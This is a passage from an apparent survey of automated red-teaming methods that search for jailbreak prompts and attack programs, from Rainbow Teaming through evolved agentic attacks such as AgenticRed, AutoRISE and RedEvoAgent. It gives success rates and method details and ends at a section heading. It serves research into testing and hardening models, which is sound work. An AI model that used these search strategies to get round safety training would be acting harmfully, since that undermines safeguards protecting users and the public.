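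These rates are not comparable with those for GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR. Here the ASR is the share of prompts in the final archive that draw an unsafe reply, and each of those prompts was selected from hundreds of attempts. The method also has no fixed list of requests. If the target refuses one request about fraud, the attacker model can write a milder one in the same category, and the judge won't penalise the change, because its instructions tell it to compare only the replies. On the 100 fixed behaviours in JailbreakBench, the method succeeded on 41 according to one classifier and only 7 according to another.

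To check the main results against human judgement, four of the authors labelled 100 replies from several archives without knowing the classifiers' labels. On average, they rated 70% as unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. They agreed with one another on 83% of the replies and with GPT-4 on 81%, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as another human rater.

The target model had no system prompt in the main tests. The team then repeated the search on Llama 2-chat 7B with two different system prompts. One asks the model to be helpful, and the other, which Meta originally supplied with Llama 2, also stresses safety.

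| System prompt | ASR according to GPT-4 | ASR according to Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Helpfulness only | 82% | 93% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 51% | 74% |

The one-paragraph system prompt thus protected nearly half the cells, as judged by GPT-4, without any change to the model's weights. Meta had nevertheless withdrawn it because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. AutoDAN also struggled with strong system prompts. Unlike AutoDAN, Rainbow Teaming can switch to another request when one fails, which may explain why it still succeeded in about half the cells.

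### What the stepping stones add

Rainbow Teaming includes a control that the AutoDAN and PAIR tests lacked, a run of many attempts that don't build on one another. In this baseline, called No Stepping Stones, the attacker model ignores the archive and writes each candidate from scratch for a risk category, then adds the attack style. Rainbow Teaming reached a higher ASR than this baseline on Llama 2-chat 7B, so building on earlier prompts worked better there than writing new ones.

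The trivia experiment makes the same comparison numerically. A question has a fitness of 1 if the small model gets it wrong and the large model gets it right, and 0.1 if it doesn't meet this condition but fills an empty cell.

| | Rainbow Teaming | Questions written from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Cells filled | 97% | 90% |
| Repetition (Self-BLEU) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

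A model that starts afresh each time can repeat itself, as PAIR's attacker model did. This may explain the last row, which may seem surprising because descendants of earlier questions ought to resemble one another. The baseline also left some cells of the archive empty, mostly those for short questions. A search can fill such a cell by shortening a question that already works, which may be easier than writing a short, difficult question from scratch.

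A second baseline, Same Cell Mutations, tests whether prompts need to move between cells. It keeps the archive but mutates each prompt only within its own category and style, so it amounts to 100 separate searches. It also did worse than Rainbow Teaming. This result supports the idea that progress in one cell helps others.

However, this comparison may involve more than one change. Rainbow Teaming picks parents evenly and sends their offspring mainly to weak cells. If offspring must stay in the parent's cell and the program still picks parents evenly, weak cells no longer get extra attempts, which could explain some of the difference. A run that allows mutations across cells but chooses destinations evenly would separate the two effects.

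### The price of variety

Each prompt in the archive has a different label, but the categories overlap, so a prompt that works under one label might work under a dozen others with a few words changed. The similarity filter is meant to keep the search from filling the archive with these near-copies.

The filter uses BLEU, a measure developed to compare machine translations with human ones. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the proportion of a text's sequences that also occur in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. The filter discards a candidate whose BLEU score against its parent is 0.6 or more.

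Suppose the parent is "The brown dog sang in the rain". Changing the last word to "snow" leaves 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 sequences of four words intact, so the candidate scores 0.81 and the filter drops it. "My sister sang in the rain" scores 0.43 and passes, although it copies more than half of its words from the parent.

Self-BLEU applies the same measure to a whole collection. It compares each text with all the others and averages the results:

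$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\ \{x_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A score near 1 means most of the phrases in each text also appear in the others. Even a varied collection scores well above 0, since any two English texts are likely to share some common phrases. The score also tends to rise with the number of texts, so it is most useful for comparing collections of the same size and kind.

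The team ran the search on Llama 2-chat 7B with and without the filter.

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR according to GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| How many times smaller the archive becomes when compressed | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Without the filter, 99 of the 100 cells held a successful attack instead of 92, but the archive was far more repetitive. The compression figures confirm this, because file compression works by removing repetition. An attacker might prefer the unfiltered archive, but a developer learns more from 92 varied successes than from 99 that reuse the same wording. The unfiltered archive is still somewhat useful for diagnosis, because it suggests that a few prompts work for almost any kind of harm, which is a weakness worth fixing.

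Both measures compare only wording. A candidate that restates its parent's idea in new words has a low BLEU score and passes the filter, which compares it only with its parent. A low Self-BLEU score therefore rules out near-copies but doesn't show that an archive contains many different ideas.

### Training on the archives

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether the archives can make a model safer. They generated 15 archives of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, 1,500 prompts in total, and used 12 archives for training and three for testing. They used Llama 2-chat 70B, with a system prompt written for the purpose, to generate a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on the prompts and their refusals.

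After this training, the success rate of the 300 test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3% (a single prompt) as measured by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as measured by Llama Guard. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench, also measured by Llama Guard, fell from 14% to 0%, so the model gained some protection against a different attack method, though PAIR had seldom succeeded before the training.

A new Rainbow Teaming search against the fine-tuned model then reached an ASR of 39%, well below the original 92% but 130 times the rate on the test prompts.

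The 0.3% success rate indicates how well the model learned to refuse familiar kinds of attack. The test prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same attacker model, examples and 100 combinations of category and style as the training prompts. For every test prompt, the training set contained 12 others written for the same combination. The search had also selected both the training and test prompts for their effect on the model before this training.

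The 39% is the share of cells in which a search can still find an attack when it starts again and uses the new model's replies. Such a search can drop attacks that the training has blocked and build on those that still work. It also makes many attempts at each cell, which can make a large difference by itself. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a model can refuse nearly every prompt in a test set and still fail against a search that keeps trying new prompts.

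The low figure is the relevant one for a developer worried about users copying known jailbreaks from one another. The higher figure is the better guide to an attacker who can keep trying, but it applies only to this attacker model, these styles and this budget.

On their project page, Samvelyan and colleagues propose alternating between the two stages, using each new search to supply data for the next round of training. They expect the model to become more robust each time. They report only one round, so it is unknown whether the 39% would keep falling or level off.

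The team found that training on the attacks did little damage to the model's general abilities. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 41.2% to 40.5%. Its helpfulness score, as rated by another model, fell from 0.518 to 0.513. The team attributes this small decline to training only on attacks and expects that adding ordinary helpful conversations would offset it.

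A model that learns only from refusals may begin to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The mathematics and knowledge tests could easily miss this likely side effect because they contain few such requests. A set of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions, such as the one in JailbreakBench, would have tested for it more directly.

### From the archive to Llama 3

Meta used Rainbow Teaming in the safety training of its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), most of the safety data came from people hired by outside vendors. To improve the quality and coverage of this data, Meta added synthetic attacks, which it produced by giving language models carefully written instructions, mutating existing prompts to fit newly discovered kinds of attack, and running Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan (2024) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended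 Worlds*, that the method was also used to evaluate the models' safety.

Meta's procedure differed from the Llama 2 experiment in its attention to excessive refusal. The developers tracked how often a model broke the safety policy and how often it refused a harmless request. They collected both attacks and borderline prompts that sound like attacks but deserve a helpful answer, and they adjusted the mix of safety and helpfulness data for each model size. The 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety.

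*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results only for the whole procedure, so Rainbow Teaming's own contribution is unknown. It may have been modest, because people wrote most of the data and Meta found quality more important than quantity. Meta's human red team also reported that multi-turn conversations generally drew more harmful output than single prompts. An archive of single prompts, however varied, can't cover multi-turn attacks.

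Researchers outside Meta have since used the method similarly. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, to reason about a request before answering. They ran Rainbow Teaming against an early version of that model, with two more attack styles and half as many iterations, and repeated the search until they had 800 prompts. The other 1,200 harmful prompts in their reinforcement learning pool came from existing datasets.

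They trained the model on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. When they used only harmful prompts, the model's reasoning became very short and it started to refuse ordinary questions, such as how to shoot a goal in football. Their method rewards safe answers instead of giving the model refusals to copy, so the Llama 2 model may not have reacted the same way. Still, the result suggests that an archive of attacks is safer to use as part of a training set than as all of it.

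## Later archive methods and the problem of defining diversity

Rainbow Teaming takes a lot of compute to run, and its archive guarantees variety only in the prompts' labels. Its earliest successors kept the archive's grid but were designed to fill it with more successful prompts or in less time. Researchers later questioned whether a grid measures the right kind of difference.

### Getting more out of each cell

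Rainbow Teaming discards the prompts it replaces. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory of its three most recent successful mutations. A language model adds a short critique of how well each mutation elicited the intended kind of harm, and the attacker model receives these critiques before it generates the next prompt for that cell.

They tested the method on Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023. With the memory, the ASR (the share of archive prompts that succeeded) peaked at 74% after about 2,000 iterations, compared with 54% for their own run of Rainbow Teaming. An attack counted as successful only if the reply broke the rule for the prompt's labeled risk category. Two of the eleven categories, specialized advice and privacy, account for about 60% of the gain. The effect of memory size was erratic. After 1,000 iterations, the ASR was 62% with two entries,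 65% with three and 49% with four. It is hard to see why a fourth entry would lower the ASR by 16 points, so some of this may be variation between runs.

In *Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2024), the attacker model writes several candidates per iteration and a scoring function ranks them. Pala and colleagues report an ASR of 95% when the scorer is a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). They describe this as "46% higher" than Rainbow Teaming, which implies a baseline of 49% if they mean percentage points, or about 65% if they mean a relative increase. Ferret also needed 15.2% less time than Rainbow Teaming to reach an ASR of 90%.

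*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell. A small judge model estimates the probability that each reply is unsafe, and the cell keeps every prompt whose reply scores above 0.6. These scores don't depend on the prompts already stored, so the program can evaluate many candidates in parallel. The experiments targeted four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each run lasted 1,000 iterations with 20 mutations per iteration. On Ministral-8B, the archives held 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

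The abstract of *RainbowPlus* gives this number alongside an ASR of 95.55%, but the two figures describe different collections of prompts. The 95.55% is for a version that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The full archive had an ASR of 87.39% on the same seed data.

Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on 400 HarmBench requests and 12 models, counting a request as a success if any of its prompts worked. Its average success rate was 81.1%, against 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores strategies in a library. Nearly all of this lead came from Llama 2, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. On the other 11 models, RainbowPlus averaged 81.3% and AutoDAN-Turbo 80.9%. RainbowPlus was about nine times faster. On GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two newest targets, however, it succeeded on only 6.0% of requests, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

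All these gains are relative to Rainbow Teaming, which does much worse when the researchers behind later methods run it. Samvelyan and colleagues reported 92% on Llama 2-chat 7B. Toh and colleagues got 54% on the same model and attribute the gap mainly to their attacker model, which had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Dang and colleagues used an attacker model with 3 billion parameters, and their Rainbow Teaming runs on Gemma-2-9B reached between 3% and 14%. These runs took 1.2 hours on average, compared with 8.4 for RainbowPlus. The later methods may well be better with small attacker models and long runs, but nobody has shown that they beat Rainbow Teaming as its own developers ran it.

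### One trick in a hundred wordings

A grid records variety only along the axes that its designers chose. Toh and colleagues reused Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles, and Dang and colleagues admit that axes set by hand can't cover new kinds of attack. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) mutates prompts by changing who appears to be asking, from a professional red-teamer to an ordinary user. A grid of risk categories and attack styles would assign two prompts that differ only in this way to the same cell and keep only one.

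A full grid can also hide a lack of variety. Suppose a model will answer anything phrased as a quiz question. The search could fill all 100 cells with quiz questions in different styles, such as slang, misspellings, or role play. Every label would be correct and every cell would hold a success, but the developer would have learned about only one weakness.

Some descriptions of Rainbow Teaming obscure this dependence on human categories. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) incorrectly describes it as evolving prompts "over a learned embedding space". The original archive uses named risk categories and attack styles, and its similarity filter compares words. A search over learned embeddings would not require anyone to choose the axes in advance, but the axes would be hard to interpret.

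### What the measures of diversity count

Researchers use at least five kinds of measure, and the quiz example would fool most of them.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of cells that hold a prompt | Whether the prompts work, and whether they share an idea |
| Evenness | How equally the successes are spread over categories | Any difference between prompts other than the category |
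| Text overlap | Shared words and phrases | The same idea in new words |
| Embedding distance | Difference in meaning, as a language model represents it | The same trick applied to different subjects |
| Distinct strategies | The number of different labels for the method of attack | Anything outside the list of labels |

Papers often report coverage alongside the QD-Score, the sum of the fitness values in the archive. If an archive has four cells, three of which hold prompts with fitness 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its coverage is 75% and its QD-Score is 2.0. Weak prompts add little to the QD-Score, but neither metric can detect repetition.

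Toh and colleagues measured evenness with Shannon's index:

$$\text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all successes that belongs to category *i*, and *k* is the number of categories. The index is 1 when every category has the same number of successes and 0 when one category has them all. It rose from 0.89 to 0.95 with the memory, so the successes were spread more evenly across topics. The index measures only this evenness, so an archive of quiz questions spread equally across the categories would also score 1.

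Text overlap has a similar limitation, and Dang and colleagues measured it only on the best prompt in each cell, so the diversity of the other 10,000 or so prompts is unknown. Their diversity score, one minus Self-BLEU on single words, was about 0.84 for both methods on Ministral-8B. It is easy to get many prompts without new ideas. Toh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for variants of their 81 successful prompts and got 271, of which 61% worked, adding about 165 successes without further search.

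Embedding distance can be used to detect paraphrases, but it is sensitive to subject matter. "Pretend you are a sailor and describe a gull" and "Pretend you are a lawyer and describe a tax" use the same device on different subjects. "As your captain, I order you to describe a gull" shares its subject with the first sentence but uses a different device. An embedding model could easily place the two gull sentences closer together than the two "pretend" sentences. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, make the same general objection to both overlap and embeddings, and prefer labels for risk and attack style. Using labels still requires someone to write the list and a judge to apply it correctly.

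### Evolving the strategy itself

Mitra's method searches over strategies directly. Each candidate is a short description that names a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a persona and a way of encoding the text. A program uses fixed templates to turn this description into a prompt. Mutation swaps one element for another, so every candidate remains a readable combination of named techniques, and a safety team can sort the results without interpreting each prompt.

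The archive sorts prompts by six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length, which makes 216 cells. The search filled 36. Every prompt carried the same placeholder request for unspecified harmful help, so its length probably depended mostly on the strategy and encoding. If so, many cells were unreachable. The program stores any candidate that falls in an empty cell, even if the target refused it, so a filled cell doesn't necessarily indicate a weakness in the target.

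A run with 30 candidates and 30 generations tries about 900 prompts. There are only 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, or about 250 combinations when the second strategy is included. Leaving the personas aside, a program could have tried every combination several times with the same number of prompts. Evolution is most useful when there are too many combinations to try them all. Here, the short list of techniques made the results readable but also kept the number of combinations small.

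Different combinations worked on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no candidate scored above 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The judge classed all of Claude's replies as ambiguous, so the search had no basis for choosing between candidates. AutoDAN and TAP had the same problem when all their prompts failed alike. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates that it misclassified about 12% of replies. Because the request named no particular harm, even a high score shows only that the model engaged with it.

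### Groups without a grid

A search can also avoid a fixed list of categories by letting groups form as it runs. In this approach, inspired by biological species, similar candidates form a group and mostly breed with one another, so a strong group can't immediately replace the rest. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares two ways to measure similarity and two rules for using it to form species.

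One similarity measure is embedding distance. The other uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and it treats two prompts as similar if each seems to imply the other. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' fittest member. Under the chain rule, it can join by being close to a well-connected member, so a species can come to include prompts that have almost nothing in common. For example, "The dog slept in the rain" can be linked to "A gull flew over Rome" through "The dog slept in the snow" and "A gull slept in the snow".

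This happened on a large scale when Shelar and Desell sorted 3,139 stored prompts into species. With implication and chains, one species contained 96% of the prompts assigned to any species, and 81% of all assigned prompts were off-topic for their species. With embeddings and chains, only 1.7% of assigned prompts were off-topic.

Species also depend heavily on how close counts as close. For embeddings and chains, the same prompts formed the following numbers of species:

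| Distance threshold | Species |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 237 |
| 0.10 | 167 |
| 0.15 | 83 |
| 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 1 |

Designers who remove the grid must still choose a distance measure and a threshold, which are harder to inspect than the list of categories they replace.

Shelar and Desell then ran ten searches with each version, using 2,000 evaluations per search and the same 50 starting prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was both the attacker model and the target. Fitness was the score that OpenAI's moderation model gave the reply for illicit content, reduced by 15% if the reply looked like a refusal.

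| How species formed | Median species at the end | Median fitness of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No species | – | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, leader rule | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chain rule | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader rule | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, chain rule | 2 | 0.80 |

The version with two species had the joint-highest fitness, so the number of species is a poor measure of how well a search is doing. The chain rule's apparent advantage over the leader rule is also uncertain. The 95% interval for its lead runs from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from just below 0 to 0.32 with implication.

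In every version, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on, but species affected which topics survived. Among candidates with a fitness of 0.9 or more, the version with embeddings and chains left 21 established species with 20 different topic labels. The version with implication and chains left 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from a single starting prompt. But prompts on 20 topics may all use the same trick, and Shelar and Desell caution that their topic labels don't establish that the target behaves differently.

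### Training attackers to differ

An alternative to storing varied prompts in an archive is to train an attacker model to produce them on demand. However, attackers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tend to produce similar prompts, as happened with the "invisible" questions of 2022.

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a reward for novelty. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the attacker model receives a higher reward for prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording and in embedding distance. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *DiveR-CT* that with embedding-based rewards, novelty stagnates as the history grows. A likely reason is that the average distance to 10,000 old prompts hardly changes after ten more are added, so the attacker model can keep getting rewarded for near-copies of a recent idea. Their method loosens the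 usual constraints on the attacker's objective and on this reward, giving the attacker more freedom to vary its prompts.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change what the attacker model is trying to do. Instead of seeking the highest reward, it learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward *R*:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}$$

If three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a model that only maximizes reward would always choose the first. A GFlowNet would choose them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. This preserves less successful prompts, but it weights each wording separately, even when many wordings express the same idea. If one trick has a hundred wordings with a reward of 0.9 each and another has a single wording with a reward of 0.8, the first trick gets 99% of the samples.

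One remedy is to choose a varied set of attack goals before training the attacker. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write many different goals, each with its own rules for judging success. They then train one attacker model to pursue these goals and to vary its attacks for each one.

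Wang and colleagues build the archive into the training. Their method, QDRT, has four attacker models based on GPT-2, and each specializes in some of the 11 attack styles. The program asks for an attack in a particular risk category *c* and style *s*, then rewards the prompt *x* by the average over the target's replies *y* of

$$p(c \mid x, y) \times p(s \mid x) \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y)$$

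A prompt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores their product, 0.36, so a harmful reply in the wrong style scores low. Judges assign each prompt to a cell after seeing what the attacker wrote, whereas Rainbow Teaming assumes that the attacker followed its instructions. The archive keeps many prompts per cell, and the attackers learn from these as well as from new attempts.

The table below gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with 14 risk categories and therefore 154 cells. The last column is the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

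| Method | Coverage | QD-Score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 45.5 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled attacks only | 75% | 64.0 | 0.55 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

QDRT's prompts were no more harmful on average than those of the other two reinforcement learning methods, but they covered more cells. Fine-tuning on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, covered as many cells as GFlowNets. Telling an attacker model which cell to target may therefore explain much of the gain in coverage.

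The comparison favours QDRT because it was the only reinforcement learning method tested whose reward included the labels used in the evaluation. QDRT still led GFlowNets by 96.2 to 71.7 when Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles. The gap between the trained attackers and the archive methods is less certain, because Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from plain lists of harmful requests, while the trained attackers started from prompts that PAIR had already improved. Those prompts alone filled 37% of the cells, nearly as many as Rainbow Teaming filled.

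### Which attacks make better training data

Developers want varied attacks mainly so that they can train models to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning on DiveR-CT's attacks made models more resistant than fine-tuning on attacks from the methods they compared it with. Wang and colleagues describe a similar advantage for GFlowNets over other trained attackers, including curiosity-driven red teaming. Both findings suggest that more diverse attacks improve safety training, although differences in attack strength could also contribute.

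The main evidence that fine-tuning on an archive makes a model safer is still the Rainbow Teaming experiment, which didn't compare its archives with any other dataset. The papers on Ruby Teaming, RainbowPlus and QDRT measure the attacks but don't retrain a target on them, so it's unclear whether their higher coverage or larger archives would produce a safer model.

A fair test would be to fine-tune separate copies of one model on equal numbers of prompts from an archive and from each kind of trained attacker, then attack every copy with a method that supplied none of the training data and check how often each copy refuses harmless requests. The same kind of experiment could measure diversity more directly than labels or distances do. If teaching a model to refuse one prompt also blocks another, the two probably exploit the same weakness, even if they occupy different cells in the archive.

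## Evolving the attack program instead of the prompt

GCG searches over tokens, AutoDAN over whole prompts, and Mitra's method over short descriptions of strategies. In all three, people wrote the procedure that produces, tests and revises the candidates, and the search can't change it. A better procedure can matter as much as better wording. TAP improved on PAIR by adding branching and pruning to its loop, which rewording a prompt could not have done. In 2026, several teams had code-writing language models do this kind of redesign.

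A guessing game shows what a search over programs can gain. One player picks a number from 1 to 100 and answers each guess with "higher", "lower" or "correct". The other starts with a fixed message, "Is it 50?" A search over wording can change this to "Could it be 50?" or replace 50 with another number, but any fixed guess is right for only one number in 100, and a library of seven fixed guesses covers only seven. A program can guess the middle of the remaining range, use the answer to discard half of it, and repeat. This finds any number in at most seven guesses, even if the question is always worded the same way.

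### Searching for a whole attack system

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, January 2026) treats red teaming as a problem of system design. Each candidate is a program that takes a harmful request and returns an attack prompt. While it runs, the program can call an attacker model, the target and the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the programs.

The search starts with an archive of two human-designed systems and their success rates. Unlike Rainbow Teaming's grid, this archive is a plain list. One generation has four steps:

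1. GPT-5 reads the archived programs and their scores, then writes three new programs.
2. Each new program attacks 16 requests from HarmBench. If it crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and repairs the code.
3. The program with the highest ASR attacks 50 requests, which gives a more reliable score.
4. That program joins the archive, and the search drops the other two.

Later programs also inherit a record of which prompts failed or succeeded. The search runs for ten generations and costs between $500 and $1,000, nearly all of it for graphics cards. GPT-5 accounts for about $10.

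Against Llama 2 7B, the best program succeeded on 96% of the requests, compared with 50% for the better of the two starting systems. The program contained its own genetic algorithm, with selection, crossover and mutation, which GPT-5 had added without being given one as a starting point.

### What the 100% counts

The result that drew the most attention is a 100% ASR on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The requests came from a part of HarmBench that the search had not used, and HarmBench's classifier judged the responses. The table compares two of the evolved programs with X-Teaming, a hand-designed multi-turn attack. The figures in brackets are average queries per success.

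| Target | Program evolved against Llama 2 | Program evolved against Qwen3-8B | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% (94) | 70% (52) | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% (221) | 44% (85) | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% (46) | 96% (20) | 99.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% (736) | 44% (53) | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 60% (957) | 54% (55) | 67.9% |

A program can stop as soon as the judge accepts a reply, so the 100% means that the search got at least one accepted reply from GPT-5.1 for every request, using about 94 queries per request, though individual prompts may have failed. The other program from the same method failed on 30% of the requests.

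The evolution did not use GPT-5.1, but attacking it with an evolved program is a different kind of transfer from reusing a GCG suffix, which the attacker sends to the new target unchanged. The program queries the new target and adjusts its prompts based on the replies, so it reuses the search procedure but runs a new search.

The lead over hand-designed attacks is also small. X-Teaming was within five percentage points on GPT-5.1 and did better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yuan and colleagues took X-Teaming's results from another paper, so gaps of a few points may come from differences in test conditions.

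### One file, one fixed test

*AutoRISE*, published by a Microsoft team in April 2026, describes a simpler loop. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, may edit a single file that contains the whole attack program. A test program that the agent can't edit, called the harness, runs the attack for five minutes and returns a score. The agent keeps the edit if the score has risen and otherwise restores the previous version. It also receives success rates for each technique and target and the judges' reasons, and it records a hypothesis about each result before editing again.

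The score combines five numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,d + 0.1\,n + 0.1\,c_{\text{harm}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{target}}$$

Here *r* is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models count as successful. Diversity *d* is the average difference in meaning between prompts, and novelty *n* is the share of prompts that don't closely resemble those of the last three cycles. The last two terms measure how many kinds of harm and how many targets the successes cover. Raising the success rate by five percentage points adds 0.03 to the score, and a fall in novelty of 30 percentage points cancels that gain.

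To test whether access to the code matters, the team ran the loop for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules.

| What the agent may change | Counterpart in the guessing game | Highest ASR | Average ASR, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | A different first guess | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and a library of templates | More fixed guesses | 83% | 64% |
| Any part of the program | A loop that uses the answers | 85% | 79% |

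The version that could change only settings soon stopped improving. The other two did almost equally well in their best cycles, but the unrestricted agent succeeded more consistently. According to *AutoRISE*, each new template restored novelty for only one or two cycles. The unrestricted agent wrote code that combined techniques and chose among them by type of harm. The ranking is plausible, but the 15-point gap in the averages comes from a single target and apparently one run of each version.

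### Why held-out targets matter

The team turned each full run into a list of 200 prompts, choosing only prompts that had succeeded against the models used in development. Testing them on the same models would overstate the method's strength, because some fit quirks of those models and others succeeded by chance, as a model's answer to the same prompt can vary. When retried, the successful prompts worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

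A held-out target is a model not used in development. The standard list came from 36 cycles against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, and the frontier list came from 150 cycles against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. JBDistill-Bench, a selection of prompts from earlier attacks, was the strongest of the eight existing prompt collections compared.

| Held-out target | Standard list | Frontier list | JBDistill-Bench |
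|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 35.7% | 23.0% |

The paper reports that the standard list's average is 17.0 points above that of JBDistill-Bench. Half of this gain depends on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the same family as a development target. Such a model is a weaker held-out test because it may share training data and weaknesses with the development target. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, a gain of 8.5 points.

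The frontier list did better on the less closely related models, averaging 33.8% with GPT-4.1 mini excluded. The paper's explanation is that strongly protected targets force the search to find weaknesses that many models share. Two lists are too few to establish this, and the frontier run also had four times as many cycles.

AgenticRed's 88% success rate on GPT-5.2 and AutoRISE's 3% measure different things. AgenticRed ran a live search, averaging 221 queries per success. AutoRISE sent prompts it had prepared for other models and did not revise them after a refusal.

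### A written skill that other attackers can use

A reusable attack procedure can also take the form of advice. In *RedEvoAgent* (August 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues evolve a short document in ordinary language, which they call a skill. It advises the attacker model, GPT-4o mini, on which of seven attack tools to use and in what order. The tools include GCG and AutoDAN. The targets are models running inside Claude Code or Codex, products that let a model edit files and run commands, so a successful attack can cause harmful actions as well as harmful text.

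The team divides the requests into training, validation and test sets. It first measures how well each tool works alone on the training requests. The attacker model then attacks those requests, and a stronger model studies the records and proposes a few edits to the document. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on the validation requests. After four rounds, the team measures the result on the test requests.

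When an attack succeeds, the credit goes to the last tool used before the success. The attacker model uses some tools more often than others, so these appear in many successful attacks whether or not they helped. If every tool in a successful attack received credit, the document's recommendations would shift toward these common tools, the attacker model would use them more, and the next revision would shift further toward them.

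Against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the evolved document raised the ASR on Agent Security Bench from 77.5% to 93.2% and reduced average tool calls per request from 3.0 to 1.8. General advice written by people achieved 78.3%. However, the best single tool achieved 91.8% without an agent to choose between tools. Without the initial tool measurements, the evolved document achieved only 76.9%. Most of the benefit on this target seems to come from knowing which tool works best.

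The document helped more on AgentHarm, a harder benchmark that grades how fully the target carries out a harmful task. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, the attacker model averaged 74.3% with the document and 34.3% without it, while the best tool averaged 67.9%.

Another attacker model can use the same document without further training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the MiniMax document to two small Qwen models, the ASR rose from 89.7% to 95.3% for one and from 83.3% to 90.6% for the other. The document also raised the ASR in Codex, from 80.8% to 90.5%, after they moved the target there from Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.5 was the target in all these tests, so they don't show whether the document works against other models. When none of the three attackers had the document, both Qwen models beat GPT-4o mini, so the choice of attacker model also made a large difference.

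### How much of this is evolution?

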